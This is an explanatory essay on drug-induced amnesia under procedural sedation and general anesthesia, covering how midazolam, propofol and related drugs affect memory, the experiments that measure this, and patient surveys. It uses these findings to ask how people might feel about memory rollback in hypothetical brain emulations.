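# How patients take amnesia from sedation and anesthesia, and what it suggests about memory rollback in emulated minds

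## What sedative drugs do to memory, and what a rollback would do

Procedural sedation is drug-induced drowsiness for a medical procedure, such as a colonoscopy or the setting of a broken bone. Under light sedation, the patient can still respond and speak. Under general anesthesia, doctors aim to make the patient unconscious, and nobody can rouse them. Many of the drugs that produce these states also cause anterograde amnesia, a failure to form lasting memories of what happens after the drug goes in. Ordinary sedation does not usually cause retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories formed before a drug or an injury.

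Millions of people receive sedatives every year. Many go home with no memory of part of the day, and few seem to mind. Their apparent calm is relevant to memory rollback in emulated minds, a technology that does not exist yet. If engineers could run a person's mind as a computer program, they could save it, let it run for an hour and then restore the saved version, and the person would have no memory of that hour. Sedated patients are probably the closest existing example of a large group of people who have agreed to something similar.

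### A colonoscopy under midazolam

Suppose a sixty-year-old woman comes in for an ordinary screening colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel.

Before the woman is sedated, her doctor talks with her about consent. *Unscheduled Procedural Sedation Multidisciplinary Delphi Consensus Guidelines, Part 2* (Green, Roback and colleagues, 2026) covers urgent procedures, but its advice on consent is general enough to fit hers. Under that advice, the clinician should explain the sedation plan, its risks and benefits and the alternatives in simple language, and should record that the patient agreed. The advice does not mention memory loss by name. Her doctor does bring it up ("you probably won't remember much of this"), and she says that suits her fine, so she knows about the memory gap beforehand and has consented to it. Clinics will vary in how clearly they tell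 real patients about the amnesia.

A nurse then injects midazolam and fentanyl, an opioid painkiller, into a vein. Midazolam is a benzodiazepine, a calming drug in the same family as Valium. Sedation sets in within three to five minutes, according to the drug's US label, Fresenius Kabi's *Midazolam Injection, USP CIV* (2024). The woman gets drowsy and stops worrying, but she does not fall asleep. She rolls onto her left side when the doctor asks her to. She asks whether the pink tunnel on the screen is really her. At a bend in the bowel she says it hurts, so the nurse gives more fentanyl, and a minute later the woman agrees it is better. The doctor finds a small polyp, tells her about it, and removes it.

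Half an hour later she is sitting up in the recovery room. She remembers the consent talk, the needle, and somebody telling her she would soon feel sleepy. Her next memory is of the recovery room, and she asks when they are going to start. She doesn't remember the joke about the tunnel, the pain, or the news about the polyp, so the doctor tells her about the polyp again. She leaves with a relative and written instructions, as Green and colleagues advise for anyone going home after sedation.

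Memory gaps like hers are typical but not universal. In the endoscopy studies that Fresenius Kabi cites, 71% of adults did not remember the instrument going in, and 82% did not remember it coming out. The label lists amnesia as one of the drug's purposes, alongside sedation and relief of anxiety, rather than as an unwanted side effect.

### Why the experience leaves no memory

Neurons signal to one another with chemicals called transmitters. Some make the next neuron more likely to fire, and others, called inhibitory transmitters, make it less likely. GABA (gamma-aminobutyric acid) is the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. It binds to the GABA-A receptor, which is also a channel through the cell membrane. Binding opens the channel, negatively charged chloride ions flow in, and the neuron becomes harder to excite.

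Midazolam binds to a separate site on the same receptor. The channel then opens more often in response to GABA, so the drug strengthens inhibition already under way (Wang, Sun and Liang, 2020, *Neuropsychopharmacological effects of midazolam on the human brain*). This causes nearly all of its effects, including calm, drowsiness, muscle relaxation and amnesia.

Psychologists divide remembering into encoding (taking in information and putting it in a form the brain can keep), storage, and retrieval. Wang and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments that midazolam impairs the encoding of new information but not the storage or retrieval of what a person learned before the injection. The woman could have given her date of birth at any point in the procedure, and afterwards she still remembers agreeing to it.

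The same division explains how she could hold a conversation that she would not remember. Short-term memory seems to survive the drug in several of the studies that Wang and colleagues review, so she could hold a question in mind long enough to answer it, but the information did not pass into long-term memory. Two other findings fit this account. The drug impairs performance more when there is a longer delay between learning something and being asked for it. And when volunteers on midazolam tried to learn pairs of images during a brain scan, the drug reduced activity in the prefrontal cortex and in the hippocampus, a structure on which lasting memory for events depends. If this account is right, the brain never stored the memory, so there is nothing to recover later, even if doctors reverse the sedation with the antidote flumazenil.

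Remimazolam is a newer benzodiazepine that enzymes break down very quickly. Like midazolam, it acts on GABA-A receptors, and flumazenil can reverse both drugs. Propofol, the other common sedative in endoscopy, also acts through GABA-A receptors, but at a different site.

A lightly sedated patient who reports no memory of a procedure may still retain some trace of it. Explicit memory is the ability to report afterwards what happened, while implicit memory is an effect of a past event on later behavior or feeling without any recollection of the event. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which people on midazolam did much worse than others on an explicit memory task, but their implicit memory was preserved. In another study, implicit memory persisted under mild midazolam sedation but disappeared, along with explicit memory, under deep sedation. These were laboratory tasks, however,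 and they do not establish that a painful fifteen-minute endoscopy leaves the same kind of trace.

### Calm, free of pain, unconscious, or unable to remember

The woman was awake, she talked, and for a moment she was in pain, but she will probably tell her friends that she slept through it. When people talk about being "put under," they conflate four things: being calm, being free of pain, being unconscious, and not remembering. A drug can produce one of these without the others.

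The official levels of sedation depend on how hard it is to get a response from the patient and how well the patient's airway, breathing and circulation function. The wording below follows *Continuum of depth of sedation*, an authorized reprint by the reproductive-health organization Ipas of the American Society of Anesthesiologists' definitions as last amended in October 2024.

| Level | What the patient responds to | Breathing without help |
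|---|---|---|
| Minimal sedation | Ordinary speech, with normal responses | Unaffected |
| Moderate ("conscious") sedation | Speech or a light touch, with purposeful responses | Adequate |
| Deep sedation | Repeated or painful stimulation | May be inadequate |
| General anesthesia | Nothing, including pain | Frequently inadequate |

A reflex jerk away from pain does not count as a purposeful response. The woman spent her colonoscopy at the moderate level, but the drug did not guarantee that. Green and colleagues stress that almost any sedative can produce any depth, depending on the dose and the patient, and that a patient can drift from one level to another during a single procedure. (Their exception is ketamine, which produces a trance with strong pain relief and amnesia and does not fit the scale at all.)

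These definitions don't mention what the patient feels or will later recall. The omission matters more because responsiveness is a poor predictor of a patient's stress and recall, according to Green and colleagues, so a patient who answers questions throughout a procedure may remember all of it or none of it.

The next table sets out what the main drugs provide at the doses that doctors commonly use for procedures.

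| | Calm | Relief of pain | Unconsciousness | Amnesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midazolam | Yes | No | Only at higher doses | Usually |
| Remimazolam | Yes | No | Only at higher doses | Usually |
| Propofol | Yes | No | Often, depending on dose | Usually |
| Dexmedetomidine | Yes | Some | Depends on dose | Uncertain |
| General anesthesia | Through unconsciousness | From added painkillers | Yes, by design | Almost always |

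The "no" under pain relief for midazolam has caused the most argument. In a letter titled *Confusion of Amnesia, Analgesia, and Sedation Really a Safety Issue*, Stewart (2000), a chief nurse anesthetist, protested that since midazolam's arrival clinicians had come to treat pain as harmless if the patient forgot it. He asked how a blood pressure of 190/110 and a pulse of 125 could pass for good care in an amnesic patient when they would count as failed care in an anesthetized one. The letter is opinion and offers no data on how common the practice was. Stewart also goes too far in denying that midazolam is any kind of anesthetic, since the US label allows doctors to use it to start general anesthesia. But he was right about pain, and Green and colleagues note that clinicians now commonly add fentanyl to midazolam for painful procedures because the patient also needs a painkiller.

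Brain scans don't seem to me to support the more comforting view that sedation eliminates the experience of pain, though they are sometimes read that way. Wang and colleagues describe a study of mild midazolam sedation in which the somatosensory cortex, which registers touch and pain, kept responding to pain, while activity linked to anticipating the pain fell. They repeat the interpretation that the drug had eliminated the experience of pain. But a calming drug would be expected to reduce dread beforehand, and a person who feels no dread can still hurt when the pain comes.

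Propofol has no painkilling effect either, but the case is less clear-cut because it tends to sedate patients more deeply. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (2004) holds that anyone receiving it should have the care that deep sedation requires, even when the doctor is aiming for moderate sedation. Green and colleagues cite randomized trials in adults that compared propofol alone with propofol plus an opioid and found no difference in reported pain, recall or blood levels of catecholamines, which are stress hormones. The hormone result is the most informative because stress hormone levels do not depend on memory, whereas patients cannot report pain they have forgotten. The meta-analysis *The Use of Propofol as a Sedative Agent in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* found more amnesia with propofol than with traditional sedation in colonoscopy (an odds ratio of 3.5), but no statistically significant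 difference across all procedures combined.

Dexmedetomidine works differently, by acting on alpha-2 adrenergic receptors, chiefly in the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of brainstem cells that helps keep the brain alert. Sahin, Erdem and Preckel (2026), in *Current Approaches to Sedation and Anesthesia in Endoscopy Units*, credit it with sedation, calm and some pain relief. They describe midazolam, but not dexmedetomidine, as amnestic. That omission is only weak evidence that patients given dexmedetomidine remember everything, but the drug is a reminder that a patient can be calm for reasons unrelated to forgetting.

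General anesthesia is the only entry in the table where doctors aim for unconsciousness itself. Even so, it is defined by something an observer can check, which is that the patient does not wake in response to a painful stimulus.

### Emulation and rollback

A brain emulation is a hypothetical computer model of one person's brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes it from a simulation, which need only produce the same outputs, whereas an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make something up, while an emulation would find the memory or report that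 there was none. Nobody has emulated a human brain. The largest piece of one that researchers have mapped down to its synapses, the connections between neurons, is about a cubic millimeter, and they had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. If an emulation did exist, its state at any moment would be data that an operator could save. A rollback would restore an emulated mind to an earlier saved state, and it would lose everything it had learned and felt since.

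Midazolam prevents most of the experience from being stored, whereas an emulated person awaiting a rollback would store the hour normally and could think back over it until the moment of restoration. The restoration would then remove implicit memory along with explicit recall, because it would return the person to exactly the saved state. If the operator saved that state just after the consent talk, the restored person would be in much the same position as the woman in the recovery room, remembering the agreement and then finding that the hour had gone. How well the calm of patients like her predicts an emulated person's reaction to an announced and agreed rollback depends on how real that calm is and whether it comes from something a rollback would share.

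## Memory experiments: what is lost, and whether the drugged person knows it

A patient's report that she remembers nothing of her colonoscopy is only a rough guide to what the drug did to her memory, because she may have dozed through part of the procedure and would have forgotten some of it anyway. To measure the drug's effect, researchers show people pictures or words at set times before, during and after the drug, and test them hours or days later. Some tests ask people to recall what they saw, while others ask them to recognize the old items in a set that includes new ones. Recognition is easier, so a study that tests only recall will usually find more forgetting. The better studies also test people who received saline or a different drug, to account for forgetting that the drug didn't cause.

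### Where the gap begins and ends

In *ED50 for intravenous midazolam-induced amnesia and its duration in surgical patients* (2021), Yan, Gao and colleagues gave midazolam to 40 patients whose lower bodies were already numb from a spinal anesthetic, so neither pain nor another sedative was likely to affect the result. Each patient saw one picture before the injection and four more over the next twenty minutes, then took memory tests the next morning. In four groups of ten, given increasing doses, the numbers who forgot were zero, four, nine and ten. The researchers estimate that half of patients would forget at 0.031 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and 95% at 0.044, or about 2.2 and 3.1 milligrams for a 70-kilogram adult.

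The start of the amnesia is hard to time because the pictures were shown only every five minutes. According to the paper, nobody forgot the picture shown five minutes after the injection, and forgetting began with the picture shown at ten minutes. That seems late for a drug that sedates people within three to five minutes.

To find when the gap ends, the same team gave 52 more patients a dose of 0.04 milligrams per kilogram and presented pictures and animal sounds in turn every five minutes for 70 minutes. The drug caused some amnesia in 88.5% of these patients. Half of the patients were forming memories again by about 24 minutes, but roughly one in twenty still was not at 54 minutes. Patients remembered pictures and sounds equally poorly.

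Results from clinics are messier. *Prospective audit* (O'Dwyer, O'Regan and colleagues, 2020) followed 104 patients in Dublin who had oral surgery under midazolam. Near the peak of sedation, staff asked each patient to remember the word "pineapple" and did not mention it again. Straight after surgery, 23% of patients remembered neither the word nor the operation. A week later the figure was 32%, so some patients had lost a memory they still had just after surgery. At both times, 22% remembered both the word and the operation. Doses ranged from 2 to 7.5 milligrams and did not obviously predict who forgot, perhaps because staff kept adding midazolam until each patient relaxed. The audit had no undrugged group, so we don't know how many patients would have forgotten the word without midazolam.

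*Reassessing pharmacologic amnesia*, a paper that warns anesthetists against relying on benzodiazepines to block memories of surgery, also describes the amnesia from a usual 2 to 3 milligrams of midazolam as incomplete and unpredictable. Patients who forget a test picture may still remember the procedure. In a trial of 40 wisdom-tooth patients given either oral midazolam or injected diazepam, amnesia was deeper for photographs than for the surgery, and how much a patient forgot of one was unrelated to how much they forgot of the other. The laboratory figures therefore probably overstate how much patients forget of a real procedure.

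### Memories from before the injection

Most of the evidence suggests that these drugs do not erase memories formed before they are given. If they did, a patient might forget the consent talk. None of the patients in the longer experiment by Yan and colleagues forgot the words they saw before the injection. *Recovery of memory retention after anesthesia with remimazolam* (Nobukuni, Shirozu and colleagues, 2023) cites a double-blind randomized trial by Bulach, Myles and Russnak (2005), which found no immediate retrograde amnesia in patients given 2 to 10 milligrams of midazolam immediately before general anesthesia.

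Nobukuni and colleagues found the same in their own trial. They randomly assigned women having breast surgery to general anesthesia with remimazolam or propofol, and analyzed 66 of them. Each woman saw a single digit just before receiving the anesthetic. A day later, every woman in both groups remembered the digit and five events from before the anesthetic, including having the needle inserted and the mask fitted. But a single digit is very easy to remember, and a test on which everyone scores 100% cannot detect a small loss.

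Two harder tests did find losses. Nobukuni and colleagues describe a study of women having cesareans under spinal anesthesia. The midazolam group recalled 58% of the cards shown one minute before the injection, compared with 88% for the unsedated group. The researchers had not assigned the women at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The evidence for propofol is a little stronger. *Propofol Modulates Early Memory Consolidation in Humans* reports that general anesthesia with propofol weakened people's memory for neutral material they had learned shortly beforehand. The effect may reach back 30 to 60 minutes. The proposed explanation is that new memories need time to become stable, and the anesthetic interrupts that process.

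The propofol result is the closest these drugs come to a rollback, because propofol affects memories the person had already formed, but it only weakens them.

### Awake and talking, but not yet remembering

In the same 2023 trial, the researchers waited until each woman could say her name after surgery, then showed her four posters (a car, a dog, a banana and an umbrella) and asked her to identify each one. A day later, the women who had received propofol remembered a median of two posters, and those who had received remimazolam remembered a median of zero.

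It is doubtful that the two groups were equally conscious when they saw the posters, although Nobukuni and colleagues regard them as such because all the women could say their names. On a brain-wave monitor, where higher scores mean a more alert brain, the remimazolam group scored 88 and the propofol group 95, so some of the difference in memory may come from leftover sleepiness. The doctors had given ten women in the remimazolam group the antidote flumazenil because they were slow to wake, and those women remembered a median of three posters. Because the doctors did not choose them at random, the comparison can only suggest that the antidote helped.

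The team then tested the antidote, flumazenil, in 44 women having breast surgery under remimazolam anesthesia (Nobukuni, Shirozu and colleagues, 2025, *Effect of flumazenil on recovery of memory following recovery of consciousness*). Half of the women, chosen at random, received flumazenil after they had regained consciousness and staff had removed their breathing tubes. Once a woman met a standard recovery score and could say her name, staff showed her a poster for a few seconds and asked her what was on it. An hour later, 95.5% of the flumazenil group remembered the poster, compared with 40.9% of the others.

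So 13 of the 22 women without the antidote had woken up, given their names and looked at a simple picture on a poster, but later couldn't remember it. Anyone who failed the memory test then saw a new poster, and all 13 remembered that one an hour later. They could form memories again, but nothing in the trial suggests that they also recovered their memory of the first poster.

The trial had weaknesses. The anesthetists knew who had received flumazenil, although the person testing memory did not. All the patients were women aged 20 to 65. They knew that a memory test was coming and may have concentrated harder than patients normally would, which probably made the forgetting look smaller than it is in ordinary practice.

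Amnesia can continue after a patient seems able to talk normally again. A patient who sits up and asks sensible questions while a doctor explains a biopsy result may later remember none of it. Neither the doctor nor a relative watching the conversation will be able to tell at the time.

### Forgetting is not just drowsiness

Sedatives seem to cause amnesia partly by making people sleepy, since sleepy people take in less. When the patients of Yan and colleagues answered normally to their names, they lost about 9% of what they saw and heard. When they answered lethargically, they lost 62%, and patients who needed louder calling or a shake lost 97%. But sleepiness doesn't have to stop a patient from responding for her to lose more than half of what happens around her.

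To separate the two effects, researchers can compare drugs at doses that make people equally sleepy. Veselis, Reinsel and colleagues did this in *The comparative amnestic effects of midazolam, propofol, thiopental, and fentanyl*, testing memory for words and pictures in 67 healthy volunteers, some of them given a placebo. The same group had already stated its view of the two most common sedatives in the title of a 1995 conference abstract, *Propofol is as good amnestic agent as midazolam* (Reinsel, Veselis and colleagues). Propofol may cause just as much amnesia while it is acting but wear off sooner, which could explain why the women on propofol remembered more in the breast-surgery trial, where patients were tested as they were waking up.

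In *Information Loss over Time Defines the Memory Defect of Propofol*, Veselis, Reinsel and colleagues (2004) studied how quickly people forget under propofol. They played participants a stream of spoken words and asked whether they had heard each one before. Some words were repeated after six seconds, with one other word in between, and others after 33 seconds, with ten in between. The researchers concluded that the memory defect lies in how information fades with time. That would put propofol's effect later than midazolam's, which Wang and colleagues place at encoding.

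### What might survive without being remembered

A sedated patient might keep some implicit memory of the missing hour, which a person restored from a saved state would not. The patient could, for example, come away with a new dread of clinics without knowing why.

In one of the most careful tests, Park, Quinlan and colleagues (2004, *The effect of midazolam on visual search*) analyzed data from 27 volunteers who received midazolam on one visit and saline on the other, about a week apart. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenter knew which was which. On each visit, the volunteers searched hundreds of screens for a target, such as a rotated letter T among rotated Ls. Half of the screens were new. The other half repeated twelve layouts, each with the target always in the same place.

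Volunteers got faster with practice on both visits, so midazolam did not stop them from learning the general skill. On salt water they also became especially fast on the repeated layouts, though none of them reported noticing any repetition. They did not show this extra gain on midazolam, so the drug had blocked a kind of learning that they were not conscious of even without it.

Park and colleagues conclude that whether midazolam blocks a memory depends on whether the memory links separate things, such as a target and its surroundings, and not on whether it is conscious. In their view, the drug badly impairs explicit memory because remembering an event means linking what happened to where and when it happened. The 2005 commentary *Drug-induced amnesia impairs implicit relational memory* accepts this interpretation.

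Some implicit learning may even improve. *Midazolam, hippocampal function, and transitive inference* (Frank, O'Reilly and Curran, 2008) defends an earlier experiment in which people learned by trial and error to pick A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over E. They then had to choose between B and D, which they had never seen together. Volunteers on midazolam recalled much less than usual but chose B over D more often. Frank and colleagues argue that the drug disrupts the hippocampus and lets the striatum, a region that learns from reward, take over. Greene objected that a drug in the bloodstream reaches the whole brain. Frank and colleagues concede that they cannot prove where it acted, but point out that Greene offers no other explanation for the improvement.

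*Implicit Memory and Anesthesia* (Linassi, Obert and colleagues, 2021) pooled 61 studies in which researchers played words to patients under deep sedation or general anesthesia and later tested for traces of those words in memory. Of 119 groups of patients, 43 (36%) showed implicit memory, but this figure is a poor guide to the share of individual patients who had it. Implicit memory appeared in 42 of 103 groups under general anesthesia and only one of 16 under deep sedation. Several of the deep-sedation studies involved no surgery, which may explain part of the difference. Patients who took a benzodiazepine before general anesthesia were less likely to show implicit memory, though this result was of borderline statistical significance.

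Almost all of this evidence concerns neutral words, letters and shapes, and memory for pain and fear could work differently. Linassi and colleagues suggest that stress hormones released during surgery may strengthen implicit learning of unpleasant information through a brain structure called the amygdala. If they are right, tests using neutral words would miss the implicit memories that matter most to patients. *Effects of midazolam on explicit vs implicit memory*, a study of young children having ear surgery, cites earlier work in which midazolam impaired explicit memory but left implicit memory intact in older children undergoing painful procedures. A patient who recalls nothing may still have learned something, but whether she keeps any fear is an open question.

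### Whether people know they will forget

In 2005 a group of psychologists published an experiment on metamemory, a person's knowledge of her own memory. Their question was very close to asking the woman, halfway through her colonoscopy, whether she would remember the pink tunnel the next day.

The volunteers took part in two sessions, one on midazolam and one on a salt-water placebo. In each, they studied pairs of items, a cue and a target, and immediately afterwards predicted how well they would remember them (predictions known as judgments of learning). Later, they saw the cues and tried to produce the targets. They also rated their confidence and gave "feeling-of-knowing" judgments, which are estimates of whether they would recognize an answer they could not produce.

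Midazolam cut recall substantially, but while studying, the drugged volunteers predicted on average that they would remember about as much as on placebo. At the later test, however, their confidence and feelings of knowing were fairly accurate, so they could tell good answers from bad ones.

The most likely reason people miss the problem while studying but notice it at the test is that they predict their future memory from how the material strikes them at the time. A pair feels memorable if it makes sense and a connection comes easily to mind, and midazolam leaves much of that experience intact. Hirshman, Fisher and colleagues (2003), for instance, found that people on midazolam could accurately name members of familiar categories but later failed to recall the items they had named. Since the thinking goes normally, the person has no warning that she will forget. She notices the problem at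 the test, when she looks for an answer and doesn't find one.

Another possible explanation is that sedated people stop bothering with the ratings and give whatever number they usually would, which would keep the average the same. Their accurate judgments at the test are only partial evidence against this, since some of the drug would have worn off by then. Predicting one's score on a list of pairs is also very different from expecting to remember a painful procedure. Still, the result fits the patients who chat through an endoscopy and show no sign of thinking they will forget the chat.

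It suggests that a period a person will not remember feels much like any other while it is happening, with no sense that it is being lost. The woman hears about her polyp and probably assumes that she now knows about it. If she does realize that she will forget, it is because she remembers her doctor's warning from before she was given the drug, which does not erase earlier memories.

A calm sedated patient probably isn't aware that she will lose the next half hour. If so, her calm is not evidence of how people feel, during an experience, about losing it.

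None of the experiments above asked people during the session how they felt about the coming gap in their memory. A better experiment would remind them partway through that they were going to forget the session, and then ask. *Co-administration of midazolam and psilocybin* describes researchers who gave volunteers the psychedelic psilocybin and adjusted repeated doses of midazolam over three and a half hours to try to keep them conscious but amnesic. The better experiment looks feasible because people in that state could answer questions about the gap.

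### Calming and forgetting come in the same syringe

Even that experiment would be hard to interpret, because midazolam reduces anxiety as well as impairing memory. A sedated person who hears "you won't remember this conversation" and shrugs may not mind forgetting, or the drug may be making it hard for her to worry about anything.

Comparing patients who forget with patients who remember would not separate the effects of amnesia from those of calm. In Yan and colleagues' figures on alertness, the patients who forget most are also the most sedated, and so probably the calmest. Researchers would need a drug that blocks memory without affecting anxiety, or a comparison group given an equally calming drug that does not cause amnesia.

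A rollback would erase an emulated person's memory without calming her while she waited for it. Unless the operator also reduced her anxiety, she would spend the hour beforehand with her usual capacity for dread and a clear memory of what she had agreed to. The calm of patients during sedation is therefore weak evidence about how she would feel. What patients say before the drug is given and after it has worn off is more useful, because the drug is not dulling their worries then.

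## Surveys and interviews: what people say they want to remember

Researchers have surveyed patients before and after procedures, but mostly about waking up, pain and nausea. Few of their questions concern forgetting, so we usually have to infer what people think of amnesia.

### Is not remembering enough?

Anesthetists tend to judge general anesthesia a success if the patient recalls nothing of the surgery. In *What do people expect of general anaesthesia?* (2017), Rowley, Boncyk and colleagues investigated whether the public agrees. They posted a survey on their own website and on Twitter, Reddit and Facebook, asking for views on several states of mind that could occur during an operation. These included dreaming, in which a person has experiences but is unaware of the operating room, and being conscious during surgery, both with and without a memory of it afterwards.

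Sixty percent of respondents thought it unacceptable to be aware of events during surgery, even if they could not recall them later. *ConsCIOUS-3* (Sanders, Carayannis and colleagues, 2021), the protocol for a later drug trial, attributes this figure to "our recent survey of the public." This is almost certainly the 2017 survey, since Sanders was one of Rowley's co-authors. Sanders has also remarked that a surprisingly large minority thought awareness was fine as long as the patient forgot it.

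The exact percentage is not very reliable. People who answer an anesthesia survey on Reddit are not a random sample of the public, and some may have had a bad experience to report. The phrase "aware of events" is also vague. One respondent may imagine hearing the surgeon's radio and another may imagine feeling the knife, so they could answer differently even if they agree about both cases.

The question was about general anesthesia, where people expect to be unconscious. A patient who wakes during the operation has not received what she agreed to, whether or not she remembers it. Under light sedation, patients are expected to be awake, so someone who objects to awareness under general anesthesia may not mind it under light sedation.

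Even so, this question is closer to an emulated person's situation than any other in these surveys, since she would also be awake during the time she later forgot. The result suggests that many people, perhaps most, care about what happens to them even if they won't remember it, but it isn't evidence that they would object to forgetting an hour that was pleasant or dull.

### What patients most want to avoid

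In other surveys, patients compared remembering an operation with other unpleasant outcomes. For *Which clinical anesthesia outcomes are important to avoid?*, Macario, Weinger and Carney (1999) gave 101 patients at a preoperative clinic a list of ten possible outcomes in simple language. The patients ranked the outcomes from most to least undesirable and divided $100 among them, giving more to the ones they disliked more. The two methods gave similar results.

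The patients ranked vomiting as the worst outcome, followed by gagging on the breathing tube, pain from the incision, and nausea. "Recall without pain" came fifth, ahead of weakness, shivering, a sore throat and sleepiness. So on average, these patients would rather have a painless memory of part of their surgery than feel sick after it.

*Main concerns of patients regarding the most common complications* (2009), a Brazilian study of the same subject, listed a normal outcome, with nothing wrong, as the tenth. The researchers counted memory only as a complication. They did not list remembering nothing as a separate outcome, so patients had no way to say that they disliked it.

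The order varies between studies. Rashiq and Bray (2003), in *Relative value to surgical patients and anesthesia providers*, had 109 patients and 30 anesthesiologists rank nine common experiences after surgery, and pain came first. In the Brazilian study, the main worries were waking with a tube in the throat, severe pain at the surgical site, and remembering being conscious during the operation. A patient who picks the last of these may dread being conscious, having to live with the memory, or both.

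The largest of these preference surveys is *A survey of surgical patients' perspectives and preferences towards general anesthesia techniques*, by Tellor Pennington, Politi and colleagues (2023). It covered 806 people in the United States who had had planned surgery under general anesthesia in the previous five years. When choosing between two anesthetics, 85% considered it important or very important that the drug work properly and not let them wake up during surgery, and 77% considered it important to avoid nausea and vomiting. Three quarters were concerned or extremely concerned about waking up during the operation, and 70% were concerned about pain.

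Waking up ranked above nausea in 2023, while recall ranked below it in 1999. Patients may have changed, but the difference in wording is a more likely explanation. Macario and colleagues specified that the recall was painless, whereas respondents asked about "waking up in the middle of surgery" could imagine pain, and perhaps being unable to move or call for help. If so, much of the fear of awareness is fear of suffering during the operation, which a promise of amnesia would not fully relieve.

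Respondents to the same survey may not have meant what researchers mean by waking up during surgery. Eighty-two of the 806, or about 10%, reported memories of it. That is at least fifty times the rate of explicit memory of surgery given by Sanders and colleagues, which is 0.1 to 0.2%. Some of the 82 may have remembered waking at the end of the operation, or a different procedure under sedation. Others may have answered carelessly.

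Patients' other fears about anesthesia are mostly about not surviving it. Medical Xpress (2010) reported on a British survey of people who had just had day surgery, in which 85% said they had been anxious about the general anesthetic and 17% had been very or extremely anxious. Their main concerns included dying while asleep, never waking up, waking during the operation, and the wait beforehand, but not the gap in memory.

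These patients accept that they will be helpless for an hour or two, but many also seem to want a say in how it happens. In the 2023 survey, 43% wanted to lead the decision about which kind of anesthetic they received, and another 28% wanted to share it with their doctors. Only 7.8% said they had fully shared in the decision.

### What patients say afterwards

After the procedure, some patients say they are glad of the gap in their memory. The clearest examples come from anxious teenagers who had dental treatment, mostly extractions, in Manchester. In *Acceptability of intravenous propofol sedation for adolescent dental care*, Dixon, Aspinall and colleagues (2019) recruited 55 patients and treated 49 of them, with an average age of 14.7. An anesthetist adjusted the propofol so that the patients could keep talking. Dentists telephoned them the next day with a set of questions.

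Forty-three patients (91.5% of those who answered) remembered neither the procedure nor the injection that numbed their mouths. Dixon and colleagues report that patients were pleased not to remember the parts that frightened them. One listed "not remembering it" among the good things about the experience. Another said, "I thought it was mad that I could not remember anything." A patient who had apparently shouted "I love Spain" while sedated knew about it only because their mother told them. These patients sound amused or relieved, and none of the published quotations expresses distress about the missing time.

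When patients did complain, it was mostly about something they remembered. Several disliked the needle in the back of the hand or the sting of propofol going up the arm. "I felt it and I did not like it," one said of the needle.

But some patients were distressed during the part of the visit they later forgot. The clinicians' notes describe one patient who screamed as the needle went in and was "intermittently very upset" during treatment. Another became tearful on realizing that the dentist had given the local anesthetic. We can therefore learn little about how such patients felt during treatment from how calm they were the next day.

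Patients did not need to forget the treatment to think well of it, either. One remembered the stitches and also that the medicine "made me feel nice." Another remembered the tooth coming out and said the sedation had helped. Overall, 90% strongly agreed they would come back for the same procedure. If patients who remember and patients who forget are both content, it may be because the drug calmed them and the tooth is gone.

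The teenagers may also have been polite because they were talking to dentists from the team. Patients who refused the needle never received the sedation, so the study could not record how they would have felt about the amnesia. Everyone in the study had been frightened enough of dentistry to need help, which gave them more reason than most people to welcome a gap in memory.

Adults, too, complain about things other than amnesia. *Patient reported outcome of adult perioperative anaesthesia* surveyed 15,040 patients after surgery in 257 British hospitals. They most often named anxiety as the worst part, and the most common sources of severe discomfort were thirst, pain and drowsiness. Only 5% were dissatisfied with any aspect of their anesthesia care. In *A comparative study of patient satisfaction about anesthesia with dexmedetomidine*, which concerned dental surgery, 98% of patients under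 general anesthesia remembered nothing of the operation. In that group, 31% named fear as the worst aspect of the anesthetic, and 22% named not being able to carry on with their daily activities. If the memory gap had bothered many of them, we might expect it to rank near the top.

Most patients in a small survey on sedation for eye procedures were satisfied with it, but their satisfaction reveals little about how they felt about amnesia. For *A Questionnaire Study on Patient Perspectives of Sedation for Ophthalmic Procedures*, Awan, Lippmann and colleagues (2025) recruited patients through clinics in Alabama and on Reddit, and could use 23 of the 36 responses they received. Of these 23 patients, 21 (91.3%) said they were likely to recommend sedation to family or friends, and 13 (56.5%) said they would consider canceling a future eye procedure if they could not have it.

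Awan and colleagues think being sedated changed some patients' minds, because eight of those 13 had not considered canceling the procedure they had just had. That doesn't follow, since they may have been willing to go ahead the first time because they knew they would be sedated.

Average anxiety fell from 4.6 out of 10 before sedation to 1.7 after it, but patients gave both ratings from memory, up to a year later. Anyone with amnesia for the procedure would have been partly guessing. The survey had no question on memory, but patients could list side effects in their own words. They mentioned fatigue, drowsiness, nausea, a dry mouth and a metallic taste, but nobody listed memory loss. They may not have had any, or may not have thought of it as a side effect.

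### Patients who think they were asleep

The colonoscopy patient's belief that she slept is common. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, notes that many people who remember nothing of an endoscopy under midazolam think they were unconscious, when they clearly were not.

Many patients who agree to "sedation" expect to be unconscious, according to *General anaesthesia in end‐of‐life care*, a paper on using anesthesia for people who are dying. Some of them will have amnesia and believe they were unconscious. Others will remember being awake and may think something went wrong.

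Patients who remember nothing of a procedure can't tell from memory whether they were awake or unconscious. In *Drifting off to sleep*, Armitage (2022), a family doctor, describes having a general anesthetic. Staff told him at least twice that he would "drift off to sleep" and later wake up, but afterwards "profound lack of experience" seemed to him a more accurate description. A lightly sedated patient with complete amnesia could say the same, even if she had chatted with the nurse for half an hour.

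This weakens the case for treating patients' calm as acceptance of forgetting. A patient who thinks she slept is calm about having been unconscious, and has no reason to ask what she felt or whether she minds having lost a conversation. An emulated person who understood rollback would know that she had been awake, and that she had perhaps spent the hour learning something or talking to a friend.

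Researchers could test how much this matters by showing patients a video of themselves talking under sedation, then asking how they felt about not remembering it. The teenager who heard about shouting "I love Spain" had a mild version of this and seems to have taken it well, but patients might react differently to a video of themselves crying.

### People who would rather remember

Some patients want to keep the memory. In *Midazolam*, a thread on an internet forum for medical students and doctors, AFibber describes having an ablation, a procedure to correct an irregular heartbeat. AFibber remembered only the first five minutes in the operating lab. The medical records, read a few months later, showed that staff put in the breathing tube 20 minutes after AFibber arrived, so about 15 minutes were missing from memory. The records also listed midazolam.

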